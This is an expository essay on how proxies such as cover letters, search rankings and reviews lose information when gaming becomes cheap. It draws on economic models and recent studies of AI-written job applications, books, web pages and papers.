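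When workers have many levels of ability instead of two, nearly everyone studies longer than they would if employers ignored schooling. Employers can still infer each worker's ability exactly, because abler workers study longer. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, Benzell and Fradkin compare this kind of signal to a tribe that makes new members kill a lion. Nobody needs the dead lion. The test works because killing one is much harder for some people than for others, so it stops working if the tribe gets guns.

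### When people also differ in how well they game

Spence's workers differ in only one way, so what they spend on the proxy reveals it. Site owners differ in at least two. One may employ three specialists in search-engine optimization while another has never heard of the trade, and this has little to do with whose pages are better. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a model with this second difference. The score that the ranker observes is

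*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

Here *η* (eta) is the page's natural level, the score it would have if nobody gained from a high one. It is also the quality the ranker is trying to estimate. The ranker gives the score, *x*, a weight of *β* (beta), so one more point of *x* earns the owner *β* more points of whatever the ranker hands out. The owner's gaming ability, *γ* (gamma), covers skill, money and willingness. Manipulability, *m*, is the same for everyone. It can stand for how easy the score is to fake or how high the stakes are, since both have the same effect on behaviour.

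The term *mβγ* is how far the owner raises the score before another point would cost more than it earns. Frankel and Kartik assume that raising the score from *η* to *x* costs (*x* − *η*)²/(2*mγ*), so each further point costs more than the last. At score *x*, one more point earns *β* and costs (*x* − *η*)/(*mγ*). The two are equal when *x* − *η* = *mβγ*, so the owner stops there.

If every owner had the same *γ*, all the scores would rise by the same amount and the order would still be right, as in Spence's case. Differences in *γ* cause the harm. With *m* = 1 and a weight of 0.7, a page with a natural level of 2 and a gaming ability of 1 scores 2.7. A worse page, with a natural level of 1 and a gaming ability of 3, scores 3.1 and ranks above it.

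To work out how much information survives, let *η* and *γ* be independent, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the score is then 1 + *m*²*β*², of which 1 comes from quality, so the score's reliability is 1/(1 + *m*²*β*²). By the shrinkage formula used earlier for ratings, this is also the best weight to give the score. But the reliability depends on the weight that people were responding to when they produced the data. A ranker who keeps re-estimating the weight can therefore stop only where

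*β* = 1/(1 + *m*²*β*²)

This is the fixed-point rule, the one that best fits the data people produce in response to it. When *m* = 1, the solution is *β* = 0.68 and the score explains 68% of the variation in quality, compared with 40% when *m* = 3.

Gaming ability accounts for the rest of the variation in the score, 32% in the first case and 60% in the second. At *m* = 3 the ranking is therefore a better guide to gaming ability than to quality. Frankel and Kartik had shown more generally in *Muddled Information* (2019) that as stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural level.

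At the fixed point, the score loses information slowly as *m* grows. Even at *m* = 10 it explains 20% of the variation in quality, because a ranker who puts less weight on the score also gives people less reason to game it. The amount of gaming, *mβ*, only triples between *m* = 1 and *m* = 10. If the ranker instead kept the weight at 1, which was correct before anyone gamed the score, the score would explain 50% of the variation at *m* = 1, 10% at *m* = 3 and 1% at *m* = 10.

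Re-estimating doesn't always lead to the fixed point, though. At *m* = 1, a ranker who starts with a weight of 1 and refits it after each round gets 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.68. At *m* = 3, the ranker gets 0.10, 0.92, 0.12 and 0.89, and the weight eventually alternates between about 0.13 and 0.87. When the ranker gives the score little weight, people stop gaming it, so it looks reliable in the next round's data. The ranker then raises the weight, and gaming resumes. In this example, refitting from scratch settles down only if *m* is below 2. Above that, the ranker has to move the weight only part of the way to the new estimate each round for it to settle.

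Competition between rankers also leads to the fixed point. A bank that relied on credit scores less than its data justified would lose out to banks that used them fully. Frankel and Kartik show, however, that a single ranker with market power can get more accurate results by committing to a weight below the fixed point.

So far, gaming ability has been treated as independent of quality, but the two are often correlated. Frankel and Kartik expect students with good schooling to have better access to test coaching too, while sellers who pay for fake reviews probably also cut corners on their products. If quality and gaming contribute equally to the variation in scores, the score explains 50% of the variation in quality when the two are independent, 75% when their correlation is 0.5, and only 25% when it is −0.5. If Frankel and Kartik are right about who does the gaming, the same amount of it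 therefore does much more harm to product reviews than to test scores.

### Cover letters before and after ChatGPT

Job applications recently became much easier to fake, and Freelancer.com kept detailed records of what happened. Employers there post small jobs, and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Anaïs Galdin explained in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they value any information beyond the price. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, Freelancer.com added its own AI tool, which writes a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile at the click of a button. Employers can't see who has used it.

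Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how closely a proposal was tailored to its job, they had one of Meta's language models grade it from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and these counted double. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero on all five job questions. In a small check, the model's grades matched a person's at least as closely as two people's grades matched each other.

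Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals highly. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved the worker's chances as much as bidding about $26 less, on jobs where the average winning bid was $113. This effect came from the questions about the particular job. Employers showed no clear willingness to pay for the general qualities.

Employers had good reason to care about tailoring. Workers who spent longer reading the job description and writing a proposal got higher tailoring scores, and the same worker's scores also rose with the time spent. Workers spent only a minute and a half on average, but among those who got the job, the ones who had spent longer were more likely to complete it with a five-star rating. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher went with a five-star completion rate about 5 percentage points higher, and this estimated link shrank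 by 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent. A tailored letter was therefore partly a sign of effort, much as Spence's model requires.

By spring 2024, the average tailoring score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and proposals written with the site's AI tool averaged 11.9. The value of a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring had fallen from $26 to $15. Tailoring also no longer predicted five-star completion. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, and the data are consistent with an effect of at most about 2 points. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower, so a high score no longer indicated effort.

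The letters' scores varied more than before, with a standard deviation of 4.6 instead of 3.0. Employers could still distinguish a tailored letter from a generic one, but they could learn little about the worker from this.

The completion figures cover only workers whom employers chose, which can hide part of the link, because someone who wins a job with a weak letter probably has other strengths. But this bias should have shrunk once employers cared less about letters, so it is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared. The reason employers were still willing to pay $15 for tailoring is less clear. They may have been slow to adjust, and so gave tailoring more weight than the fixed-point rule would. They may also have valued something that star ratings miss.

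### A simulated market without letters

Nobody can observe ability directly, so these observations don't show which workers lost jobs as a result. Galdin and Silbert estimated ability with a model like Spence's, in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT and inferred each worker's ability from the effort and price the worker chose. Tailoring had a 0.55 correlation with estimated ability, so it explained only about 30% of the variation even when people wrote their own letters. A worker's reputation on the site and other visible characteristics explained only about 3%.

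They then simulated the same market with letters that carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth of the ability range 19% less often, and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs and so asked for more money, but they could no longer show that they were worth it. Employers were about as well off as before, because they got weaker workers but paid them less.

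The 19% and 14% are simulated figures, and the real effects may have been milder because employers still gave tailoring some weight in 2024. The simulation also leaves out everything else that language models changed, including how well a weak programmer can now do the job. And it assumes that effort reveals ability. If some able workers just dislike writing proposals, the model will have put them in the wrong fifth.

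### Did employers hire worse workers?

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing from the months around the tool's launch. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so they compared these workers with the rest. They measured tailoring by the keywords a letter shared with the job description, giving more weight to rarer words. Using the tool raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained the most from access to it.

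Before the tool's launch, more tailored letters were clearly more likely to get a reply from the employer. Afterwards, this link weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with 29% for those who hadn't. Even among letters written without the tool, the link to replies weakened by 36%. Some of their writers may have used ChatGPT instead, but others presumably did the work themselves and got less credit for it because employers couldn't tell the difference.

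Employers relied more on a worker's reputation on the site, which AI couldn't write. The link between reputation and the chance of a reply became 22% stronger. That probably helps workers with a long record and hurts newcomers, who have no past jobs to point to and could once make up for this with a good letter.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed, or in wages. These findings seem to conflict with the simulation, in which employers hire many more weak workers, perhaps because a job counts as completed whether the work was excellent or barely acceptable. Completion rates hardly changed in Galdin and Silbert's data either.

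The two teams disagree about how well reputation can replace letters. Cui and colleagues suggest that work histories partly made up for the lost information. If Galdin and Silbert are right that visible characteristics explain only 3% of the variation in ability, reputation can't have made up for much. Neither study measures the quality of the finished work well enough to settle this. Cui and colleagues' data also stop five months after the launch, so the study could easily have missed a slow decline.

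### Better letters but no more interviews

Employers on Freelancer.com can check an applicant's past jobs, but firms that hire new graduates have much less information. In *Labor Market Signals*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students at two Dutch universities write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT after a ten-minute lesson in writing prompts. Two recruiters from the relevant firm, who didn't know about the experiment, then graded each letter.

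Access to ChatGPT improved the letters by more than 0.2 standard deviations, and weaker applicants gained most. But it didn't improve applicants' chances of an interview. The recruiters cared mainly about the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the letter. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with the section on motivation, without much success. ChatGPT reduced grammatical mistakes by 39%, but it also introduced longer words, and the recruiters didn't find the letters any clearer overall. It mostly improved parts that hardly affected the decision, such as the introduction and conclusion.

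Part of the letter therefore remained hard to fake, and recruiters were already giving that part most of the weight. This may not have lasted, because the students used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than those now available. The experiment also had only 137 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect on interviews.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters and did no better than chance at telling which writers had access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which writers did, the recruiters rated the best letters written without it more highly and were more likely to invite those applicants. A good letter thus kept some of its value when recruiters knew it was written without ChatGPT, but they couldn't tell this by reading it. Abbas Nejad and colleagues estimated that AI-written letters reduce the efficiency of matching workers to jobs by up to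 0.8%, because firms discount every application and make worse choices. This figure comes from a model fitted to the experiments, not from actual hires.

### Could cheap writing make a signal sharper?

In both the Dutch experiment and Cui and colleagues' data, AI helped weak writers most. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that this isn't inevitable, and that in some settings AI could make it easier to recognize experts. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of four parts:

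pitch = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

Everyone puts in the same effort in equilibrium, so effort doesn't affect the comparison. The outcome depends on the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do and negative if they gain less.

For example, if expertise and noise each have a variance of 1, the pitch explains 50% of the variation in expertise without AI. If AI adds a boost that varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to expertise, the boost acts as extra noise, and the pitch explains only 44%. The figure is 32% if the boost's correlation with expertise is −0.5, so that novices tend to gain more, and 57% if the correlation is +0.5. With these numbers, AI makes the pitch more informative once the correlation exceeds about 0.22.

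In Frankel and Kartik's model, the score matches quality perfectly before anyone games it, so gaming can't make it more informative, even if the best candidates are also the best at gaming. Cowgill and colleagues instead start with a pitch that already contains noise. If AI widens the gap between experts and novices, the same noise hides less of that gap.

When only some workers have access to AI, letters can become less informative even if the tool doesn't favour weak writers. In an earlier version of their paper, Cui and colleagues modelled this case, assuming that AI improves every letter by the same amount when it is used. A good letter then becomes weaker evidence of a good worker, because it may come from an average worker with the tool. If everyone got the same boost, the gaps between letters would not change and no information would be lost.

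Cowgill and colleagues give an informal example of experts gaining more from AI. The science presenter Cleo Abram and a trained artist each made pictures with and without DALL·E, an AI image generator, and 3,000 people judged the pictures without knowing who had made them. Both did better with DALL·E, but the artist gained more because she knew which techniques and historical styles to ask for.

To test the idea, the researchers recruited 343 people. Some wrote applications for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others wrote pitches for new businesses in retail or education. Each person had experience in only one of their two fields but wrote about both, first without ChatGPT and then with permission to use it for a rewrite. The researchers therefore knew which texts came from people with experience in the field. They asked 801 people who had hired or invested in these fields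 to guess, and told them which texts ChatGPT had helped with.

Access to ChatGPT made the guesses 4–9% less accurate, depending on the measure. It improved the novices' pitches more than the experts', narrowing the gap between them. The estimated covariance between expertise and improvement from ChatGPT was slightly negative, though the data can't rule out zero with much confidence. The evaluators also became 6–9% more interested in costlier evidence such as a background check.

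Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, by contrast, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and evaluators became better at telling the two groups apart. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who know an industry also know its English vocabulary, and can use it to direct ChatGPT even if their general English is weak. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

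Two limitations of the experiment affect how widely the 4–9% applies. The participants came from an online research platform and earned about $12 an hour, and Fradkin objected that nobody in the data-science sample was really an expert. Cowgill replied that the theory only needs some people to know more than others. That is enough to test the direction of the effect, but its size might be quite different among real applicants. The evaluators also knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, whereas employers on Freelancer.com had to guess, which may add to the errors.

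AI can also make a signal more informative by reducing noise. Bad grammar can hide a good programmer's ability, and correcting it may help employers see that ability. Abbas Nejad and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, in which job seekers on a freelance site got software that suggested corrections to their writing. More of them found work, and, as Cui and colleagues note, employers were no less satisfied with them afterwards. But the software couldn't write an application from nothing, so applicants still had to supply the content.

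The effect of making a proxy easier to raise therefore depends mainly on who benefits. The proxy gets better if good candidates gain more than bad ones by enough to outweigh any new noise, and worse if the gains are unrelated to quality or go mostly to bad candidates. Spence's condition is similar, but it concerns the effort or money people need to raise the proxy. For cover letters, the evidence mostly suggests that the proxy got worse. Weak writers gained most on Freelancer.com and in the Dutch experiment, and the only clear exception is the group from non-English-speaking countries.

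Cowgill suspects that the design of the test is often to blame. On a task with a low ceiling, such as a cover letter, many good candidates may already be near the highest possible mark. AI can then barely improve their work, while weak candidates have plenty of room to catch up. Fradkin suggested a take-home data analysis, which has a much higher ceiling. AI would improve the weakest answers, but a skilled analyst could use the same tools to go much further. This stops working once AI can do the whole task as well without guidance, because the expert and the novice then hand in the same answer.

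## How the pool being ranked changes: the shifting prior

When an expert and a novice give the same answer, an employer can judge them only by how common experts are among the applicants. That share is the prior, and Krause warned in the 2010 article that the prior shifts in social systems. Most of the article is about a separate change, site owners becoming more skilled at getting bad pages past the ranker. Both changes fill the results with bad pages, and the article doesn't distinguish between them.

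Of the 1,000 pages in our example, 100 are good at first, 80% of the good pages and 10% of the bad ones pass, and a passing page has a 47% chance of being good. If the owners of bad pages learn how to get links and their pass rate rises to 30%, 270 bad pages pass instead of 90, and the chance falls to 23%. This changes only the likelihood, because the share of good pages is still 10%. If that share falls to 2% and the pass rates stay at their original levels, only the prior changes, and the chance falls to 14%, as we saw earlier. If both things happen, 16 good pages and 294 bad ones pass, and the chance is 5%.

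| Chance that a passing page is good | 10% of pages are good | 2% of pages are good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of bad pages pass | 47% | 14% |
| 30% of bad pages pass | 23% | 5% |

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the first change divides the likelihood ratio by 3 and the second divides the prior odds by about 5.4, so together they divide the posterior odds by about 16. A new trick for getting links can also lift bad pages above good ones, whereas a fall in the share of good pages leaves more bad pages for each good one without changing the order.

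The share of good pages can fall because bad pages are added or because good ones disappear. If 4,000 bad pages join the original 1,000, only 2% of the total are good, but 80 good pages still pass. If about 82 of the 100 good pages disappear instead, the share is again 2%, but only about 15 good pages pass. In both cases, a passing page picked at random has a 14% chance of being good. But in the second case, no ranking can show readers most of the good pages, because they no longer exist.

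### More books and a lower average

Language models have made it much easier to write a book. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) measured the effect on Amazon e-books in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*. According to NBER's summary of their work, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Average quality fell, as measured by the number of reader ratings each book received, adjusted for its time on sale.

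That measure is imperfect because the number of readers hasn't tripled, so the average book would collect fewer ratings even if books were as good as ever. But in a later version of the paper, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel also ran an AI detector on more than 50,000 randomly chosen titles. The share with detected AI text rose from roughly zero in 2022 to 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025. These books had lower star ratings and fewer readers, while human-written books held steady in number and quality. The average therefore seems to have fallen because books with AI text entered the market.

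The number of good books can rise while average quality falls. Suppose 1,000 books appear each month, their quality follows a bell curve, and we call the best 100 good. The weakest of those is 1.28 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose 3,000 books appear each month, with the same spread but an average 0.45 standard deviations lower. The prior, which is the share of books that meet the old standard, falls from 10% to 4.2%, but the number of good books rises from 100 to 125.

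The very best books won't necessarily improve, because outstanding quality is so rare on a bell curve that tripling the number of attempts may not make up for the lower average. In this example, the tenth-best book gets slightly worse, falling from 2.33 to 2.26 standard deviations above the old average. Reimers and Waldfogel similarly found that the top 100 releases in each category and month were about as good as before, but the next thousand were better.

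Whether a reader gains from this depends on the ranking. Someone who picks a new release at random does worse than in 2022, while someone with a reliable way to find the best few hundred does better. The January version of the paper estimated that AI could eventually raise the value readers get from the book market by a quarter to a half. The revised version estimates a 7% gain in 2025.

The share of AI books is a poor measure of the share of bad ones. In the revised version, Reimers and Waldfogel attribute most of the quality gap between AI books and others to who wrote them. Writers whose earlier books had sold poorly were much more likely to use AI tools. The gap has also been shrinking.

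### Do the good producers leave?

Economists have long had a reason to fear that good producers will leave a market first. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) considered used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is bad (a lemon) and the buyer doesn't. Suppose cars are worth anything from $0 to $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the best of those cars leave the market, and the rest are worth only about $560 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less than that price to buyers on average, so none sell, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

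Bad pages that pass take visitors from good pages and reduce what they earn. Suppose the pages that pass share $17,000 a year in advertising equally. When 170 pass, each gets $100. A good page has an 80% chance of passing, so its owner can expect $80, which more than covers the $45 it costs to keep the page up to date. If the bad pages' pass rate then rises to 30%, 350 pages share the money and the owner of a good page can expect only $39. Good pages close until about 40 are left, when the expected income from each is back up to $45 and covers its cost.

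Gaming has then changed the prior as well as the likelihood. Only about 4% of the pages are good, and a passing page has an 11% chance of being good, instead of the 23% we would get if only the likelihood had changed.

Exit stops at 40 pages because every page that closes leaves more money for the others. In Akerlof's market, each departure lowers the price buyers will pay and drives out the next seller. Pages would keep leaving a ranking in the same way if visitors noticed the worse results and stopped coming, because the $17,000 would shrink too.

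Some evidence suggests that rewards are falling. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books and matched them to daily Amazon sales. A fifth of the books were more than 25% AI text, and these earned 11.3% of the revenue. For books with no AI text, revenue per selling book around launch fell from 2023 to 2025 in seven of eight genres. It rose by 35% in the eighth, a group of fantasy, supernatural and horror titles where AI text appeared latest and was least common.

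This is what we would expect if AI books were taking readers from the others, but the data are observational, and revenue per book rose in 2024 before it fell. They also found that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. This is weaker evidence because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. The first quarter therefore had only new releases, while later quarters include a growing stock of older titles that probably sell more slowly.

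Lower earnings haven't yet driven established writers away. Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI had not displaced authors who were active before language models, and that these authors had increased their output.

Artists left a large stock-image platform after it began accepting AI images in December 2022. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared its markets with others on the same platform where legal concerns kept AI images out. The number of monthly active sellers rose by 88%, while sellers who worked without AI left at a rate of about 23%, or 230 a month. Yet the quality of new images, measured by predicted sales, rose by about 2%. Part of the increase came from sellers who stayed and didn't use AI, which suggests that the weaker sellers had left, rather than the better ones, who would leave first in a market for lemons.

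Quality is easier to see on the platform than in a used-car market. Buyers can see an image before choosing it, the platform labels AI images, and its staff check every submission for technical quality and originality. Exit may do more harm where quality is hard to see, such as in medical advice in search results.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) predicts a third pattern, in which the market splits into producers who leave, those who use AI and those who work by hand, with a gap in the middle of the quality range. The book data don't show such a gap so far, since the improvement was in the ranks just below the top.

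### Effort moved from quality to the proxy

The pool can get worse even if nobody enters or leaves. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed workers who divide their attention between several tasks when the employer can't measure all of them equally well. A bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can therefore be better, even when some of the output can be measured well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

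Suppose the owners of 40 of the 100 good pages stop checking facts and spend the time getting links. Their pages become bad, but all 40 pass. Now 48 good pages and 130 bad ones pass, so the chance that a passing page is good falls from 47% to 27%. The number of passing pages rises only from 170 to 178.

Pursuing a proxy can also improve the work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when this happens. One of their examples is a class with a test and homework. A student can cheat on the test, copy the homework from the internet, or study. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 to each. Cheating raises the test mark fastest, and copying raises the homework mark fastest. But if the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks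 in total and an hour of cheating or copying only 3, so even a student who cares only about marks will study.

The weights have to be reasonably balanced. If the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, an hour of cheating on it again raises the grade more than an hour of studying. If an hour of studying added only 1 mark to each piece of work, no weighting would make it worthwhile, because twenty minutes of cheating and twenty of copying would earn the same marks.

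For each piece of work, Kleinberg and Raghavan divide the marks per hour from studying by the marks per hour from cheating or copying, and add the two results. If the sum is at least 1, some weighting will get the student to spend all the time studying. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3, or 4/3. They also proved that if any grading rule that rewards higher marks can achieve this, a simple weighted sum can too.

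The same reasoning applies to a restaurant on a review site. It can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food both improves its reviews and brings in more visitors. But the ranker has to know how much each kind of effort raises each score, and these rates can change. If a new tool doubled the speed of both cheating and copying, the sum in the classroom example would fall from 4/3 to 2/3, and no weighting would make studying worthwhile.

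A pass mark can also encourage manipulation. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people choosing between real improvement, which takes more effort but always works, and manipulation, which takes less effort but may fail. People close to the pass mark manipulate, because they need only a little luck. People further away improve if the effort required is low enough. Otherwise, everyone who makes any effort manipulates.

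Marinos described the best outcome with a joke based on Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic, writing that sufficiently advanced spam is indistinguishable from content. If even a careful judge can't tell the two apart, a page written purely to rank well is a good page, whatever its author's motives, and it raises the prior. But the page is an ordinary false positive if only the ranker can't tell the difference, as with the well-tailored cover letters on Freelancer.com that no longer predicted good work.

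### A contest between two creators

In the examples so far, each page was either good or bad. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a model in which people who make online content choose how good to make it, and the ranking rule determines the whole distribution of quality.

In a simple version, two creators each make one item. They choose its quality, *q*, and its amount of clickbait, *c*, at a cost of

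*q* + *γc*

where *γ* (gamma) is between 0 and 1, so clickbait is cheaper than quality. The platform ranks by engagement, *q* + *c*, and shows the user the item with more of it. The creator of that item earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The user likes quality and dislikes clickbait, so the item is worth *q* − *c* to them, and they will leave if this is negative.

Raising engagement with clickbait costs less than raising it with quality, so each creator adds clickbait until any more would make the user leave, at *c* = *q*. An item of quality *q* therefore costs (1 + *γ*)*q*. A better item can carry more clickbait before the user leaves, so quality and clickbait rise together.

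Neither creator can settle on one level of quality, because the other could beat it by offering slightly more. Both therefore vary their quality at random, and competition drives their expected profit to zero. An item's chance of winning must then equal its cost, (1 + *γ*)*q*. This makes every quality from 0 to 1/(1 + *γ*) equally likely. The user sees the better of two such items, which on average has two thirds of the maximum quality:

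average quality seen = (2/3)/(1 + *γ*)

If clickbait is free, this is 0.67, the same as on an ideal platform that could rank by quality directly. If clickbait costs half as much as quality, it is 0.44, and it approaches 0.33 as the two costs become equal. Making clickbait more expensive lowers quality because creators spend as much as the prize is worth, so spending more on clickbait leaves less for quality.

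The result depends on the assumption, which Immorlica and colleagues make throughout, that clickbait takes less effort than quality. By the same arithmetic, if *γ* rose above 1, creators would drop clickbait altogether and average quality would return to 0.67. A platform could therefore do harm by making gaming slightly harder, even if making it much harder could do good.

Users gain nothing from the higher quality in this example, because the clickbait cancels out the benefit. Suppose an item made with no effort is worth 1 to the user, and adding clickbait takes no effort. Under the engagement ranking, creators still add clickbait until their items are worth 0 to the user. If the platform picked items at random, creators would have no reason to add quality or clickbait, and the user would get an item worth 1. Ranking by engagement can therefore be worse for users than not ranking at all.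 When users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate, either engagement ranking or random selection can be better for them.

The prior therefore depends on the ranking rule. In the first example, ranking by quality spreads quality evenly from 0 to 1, ranking by engagement spreads it from 0 to 1/(1 + *γ*), and random choice leaves all quality at 0. A prior estimated under one rule may be badly wrong under another, much as in the Lucas critique.

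Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and gaming on Twitter, using survey data from 1,730 people who each rated about ten posts in each of two feeds. They measured gaming by the anger in a post and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological feed. For non-political posts in the chronological feed, it was essentially zero. The test is weak evidence about quality because likes are also a form of engagement, so anger may have earned them directly.

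### Why the ranker may not notice

At first, 170 of the 1,000 pages passed. If the engineers count again a few years later and still find 170, nothing may have changed, or it may be that only 2% of pages are now good and 15.7% of bad pages pass, which gives 16 good pages and 154 bad ones. A passing page has a 47% chance of being good in the first case and a 9% chance in the second.

If *g* is the share of good pages and *b* is the pass rate for bad ones, the count gives only one equation:

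share that pass = 0.80 × *g* + *b* × (1 − *g*)

As in the earlier example with 125 passing pages, more than one combination fits. If 17% of pages pass, *g* could be anywhere from 0 to 21%, and the chance that a passing page is good could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Statisticians have a standard way to update a prior without checking quality again, called label-shift estimation. It assumes that the share of good items may have changed, but that good and bad items still score as they did before. If *b* is still 10%, the equation gives

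*g* = (share that pass − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10)

The estimate is 10% when 17% pass and 2% when 11.4% pass. The 2% estimate is correct if nobody has learned to game the proxy. The method suits diseases because infection can spread without changing how the test reacts to infected or uninfected people.

Gaming breaks the assumption because it is meant to raise the scores of bad pages. If 2% of pages are good and 15.7% of bad ones pass, the method still estimates that 10% are good, so the engineers see no change. If 2% are good and 30% of bad ones pass, 31% of all pages pass, and the method estimates that 30% are good. The pool has become much worse, but the engineers would conclude that the share of good pages had tripled. To find out what happened, they need careful judges to look at a fresh sample of pages.

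### How much of the web is AI text?

AI detectors also make mistakes, so estimates of how much of the web contains AI text need a similar correction. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied detectors to 5.1 million pages that an archive had collected between January 2019 and August 2026. Pages from before 2022 contain hardly any AI text, so they show how often each detector flags human writing by mistake. Texts with known authorship show how much AI text each detector misses. The researchers allowed these error rates to differ between kinds of page, and allowed the rate of false alarms to drift after the early period.

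They estimate that about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on American government and university sites. Pages in English were nearly twice as likely to contain AI text as pages with no English.

Visokay and colleagues also sorted sites by PageRank. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, the 90% of sites with the lowest scores. Differences in language, page length and type of site explained little of the gap. AI text has therefore spread fastest on pages that a link-based ranking would place low, so the 24% probably overstates how much of it a searcher sees.

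The estimate depends on how well the researchers have tracked the detectors' errors. If writers learn to edit AI text until it passes a detector, the detector will miss more of it, and the estimate will be too low unless somebody measures the new miss rate. Neither the 24% nor the gap between the groups measures quality, because a small firm's opening-hours page counts as AI text if the firm used AI to correct the grammar, while a careless article by a person doesn't.

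Other counts vary widely depending on what they include. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found signs of AI in 9.1% of about 185,000 articles from summer 2025. The French streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Such tracks made up more than half of all new uploads on peak days, but they accounted for only 1–3% of listening.

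Deezer caused part of the difference itself. In October, Wendel (2026) wrote on the company's behalf in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. The low share of listening therefore doesn't show how much people would have liked the music.

Deezer judged that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). Deezer sells its detection technology, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The figures also don't measure how the tracks sound. But if they are roughly right, AI tracks changed the pool while fake streams distorted the proxy, often on behalf of the same people.

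### Scientific papers before and after language models

In science, good writing was once some evidence of good research, because both took care. Kusumegi and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024 to test how language models affected this proxy. About 1.2 million came from arXiv, which is strongest in mathematics, physics and computer science; 676,000 from SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities; and 221,000 from bioRxiv, which covers biology.

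The researchers identified AI-assisted papers by comparing the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those earlier abstracts. After their first abstract flagged as AI-assisted, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who hadn't adopted AI.

Output rose most for authors who probably found English hardest. The researchers guessed who they were from names and institutions, which is a crude method. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43.0% on arXiv, 88.9% on SSRN and 89.3% on bioRxiv. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the gains ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN.

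Gains of this size change the pool even if no new authors enter. If half of all authors adopt AI and then write 50% more, their share of papers rises from 50% to 60%.

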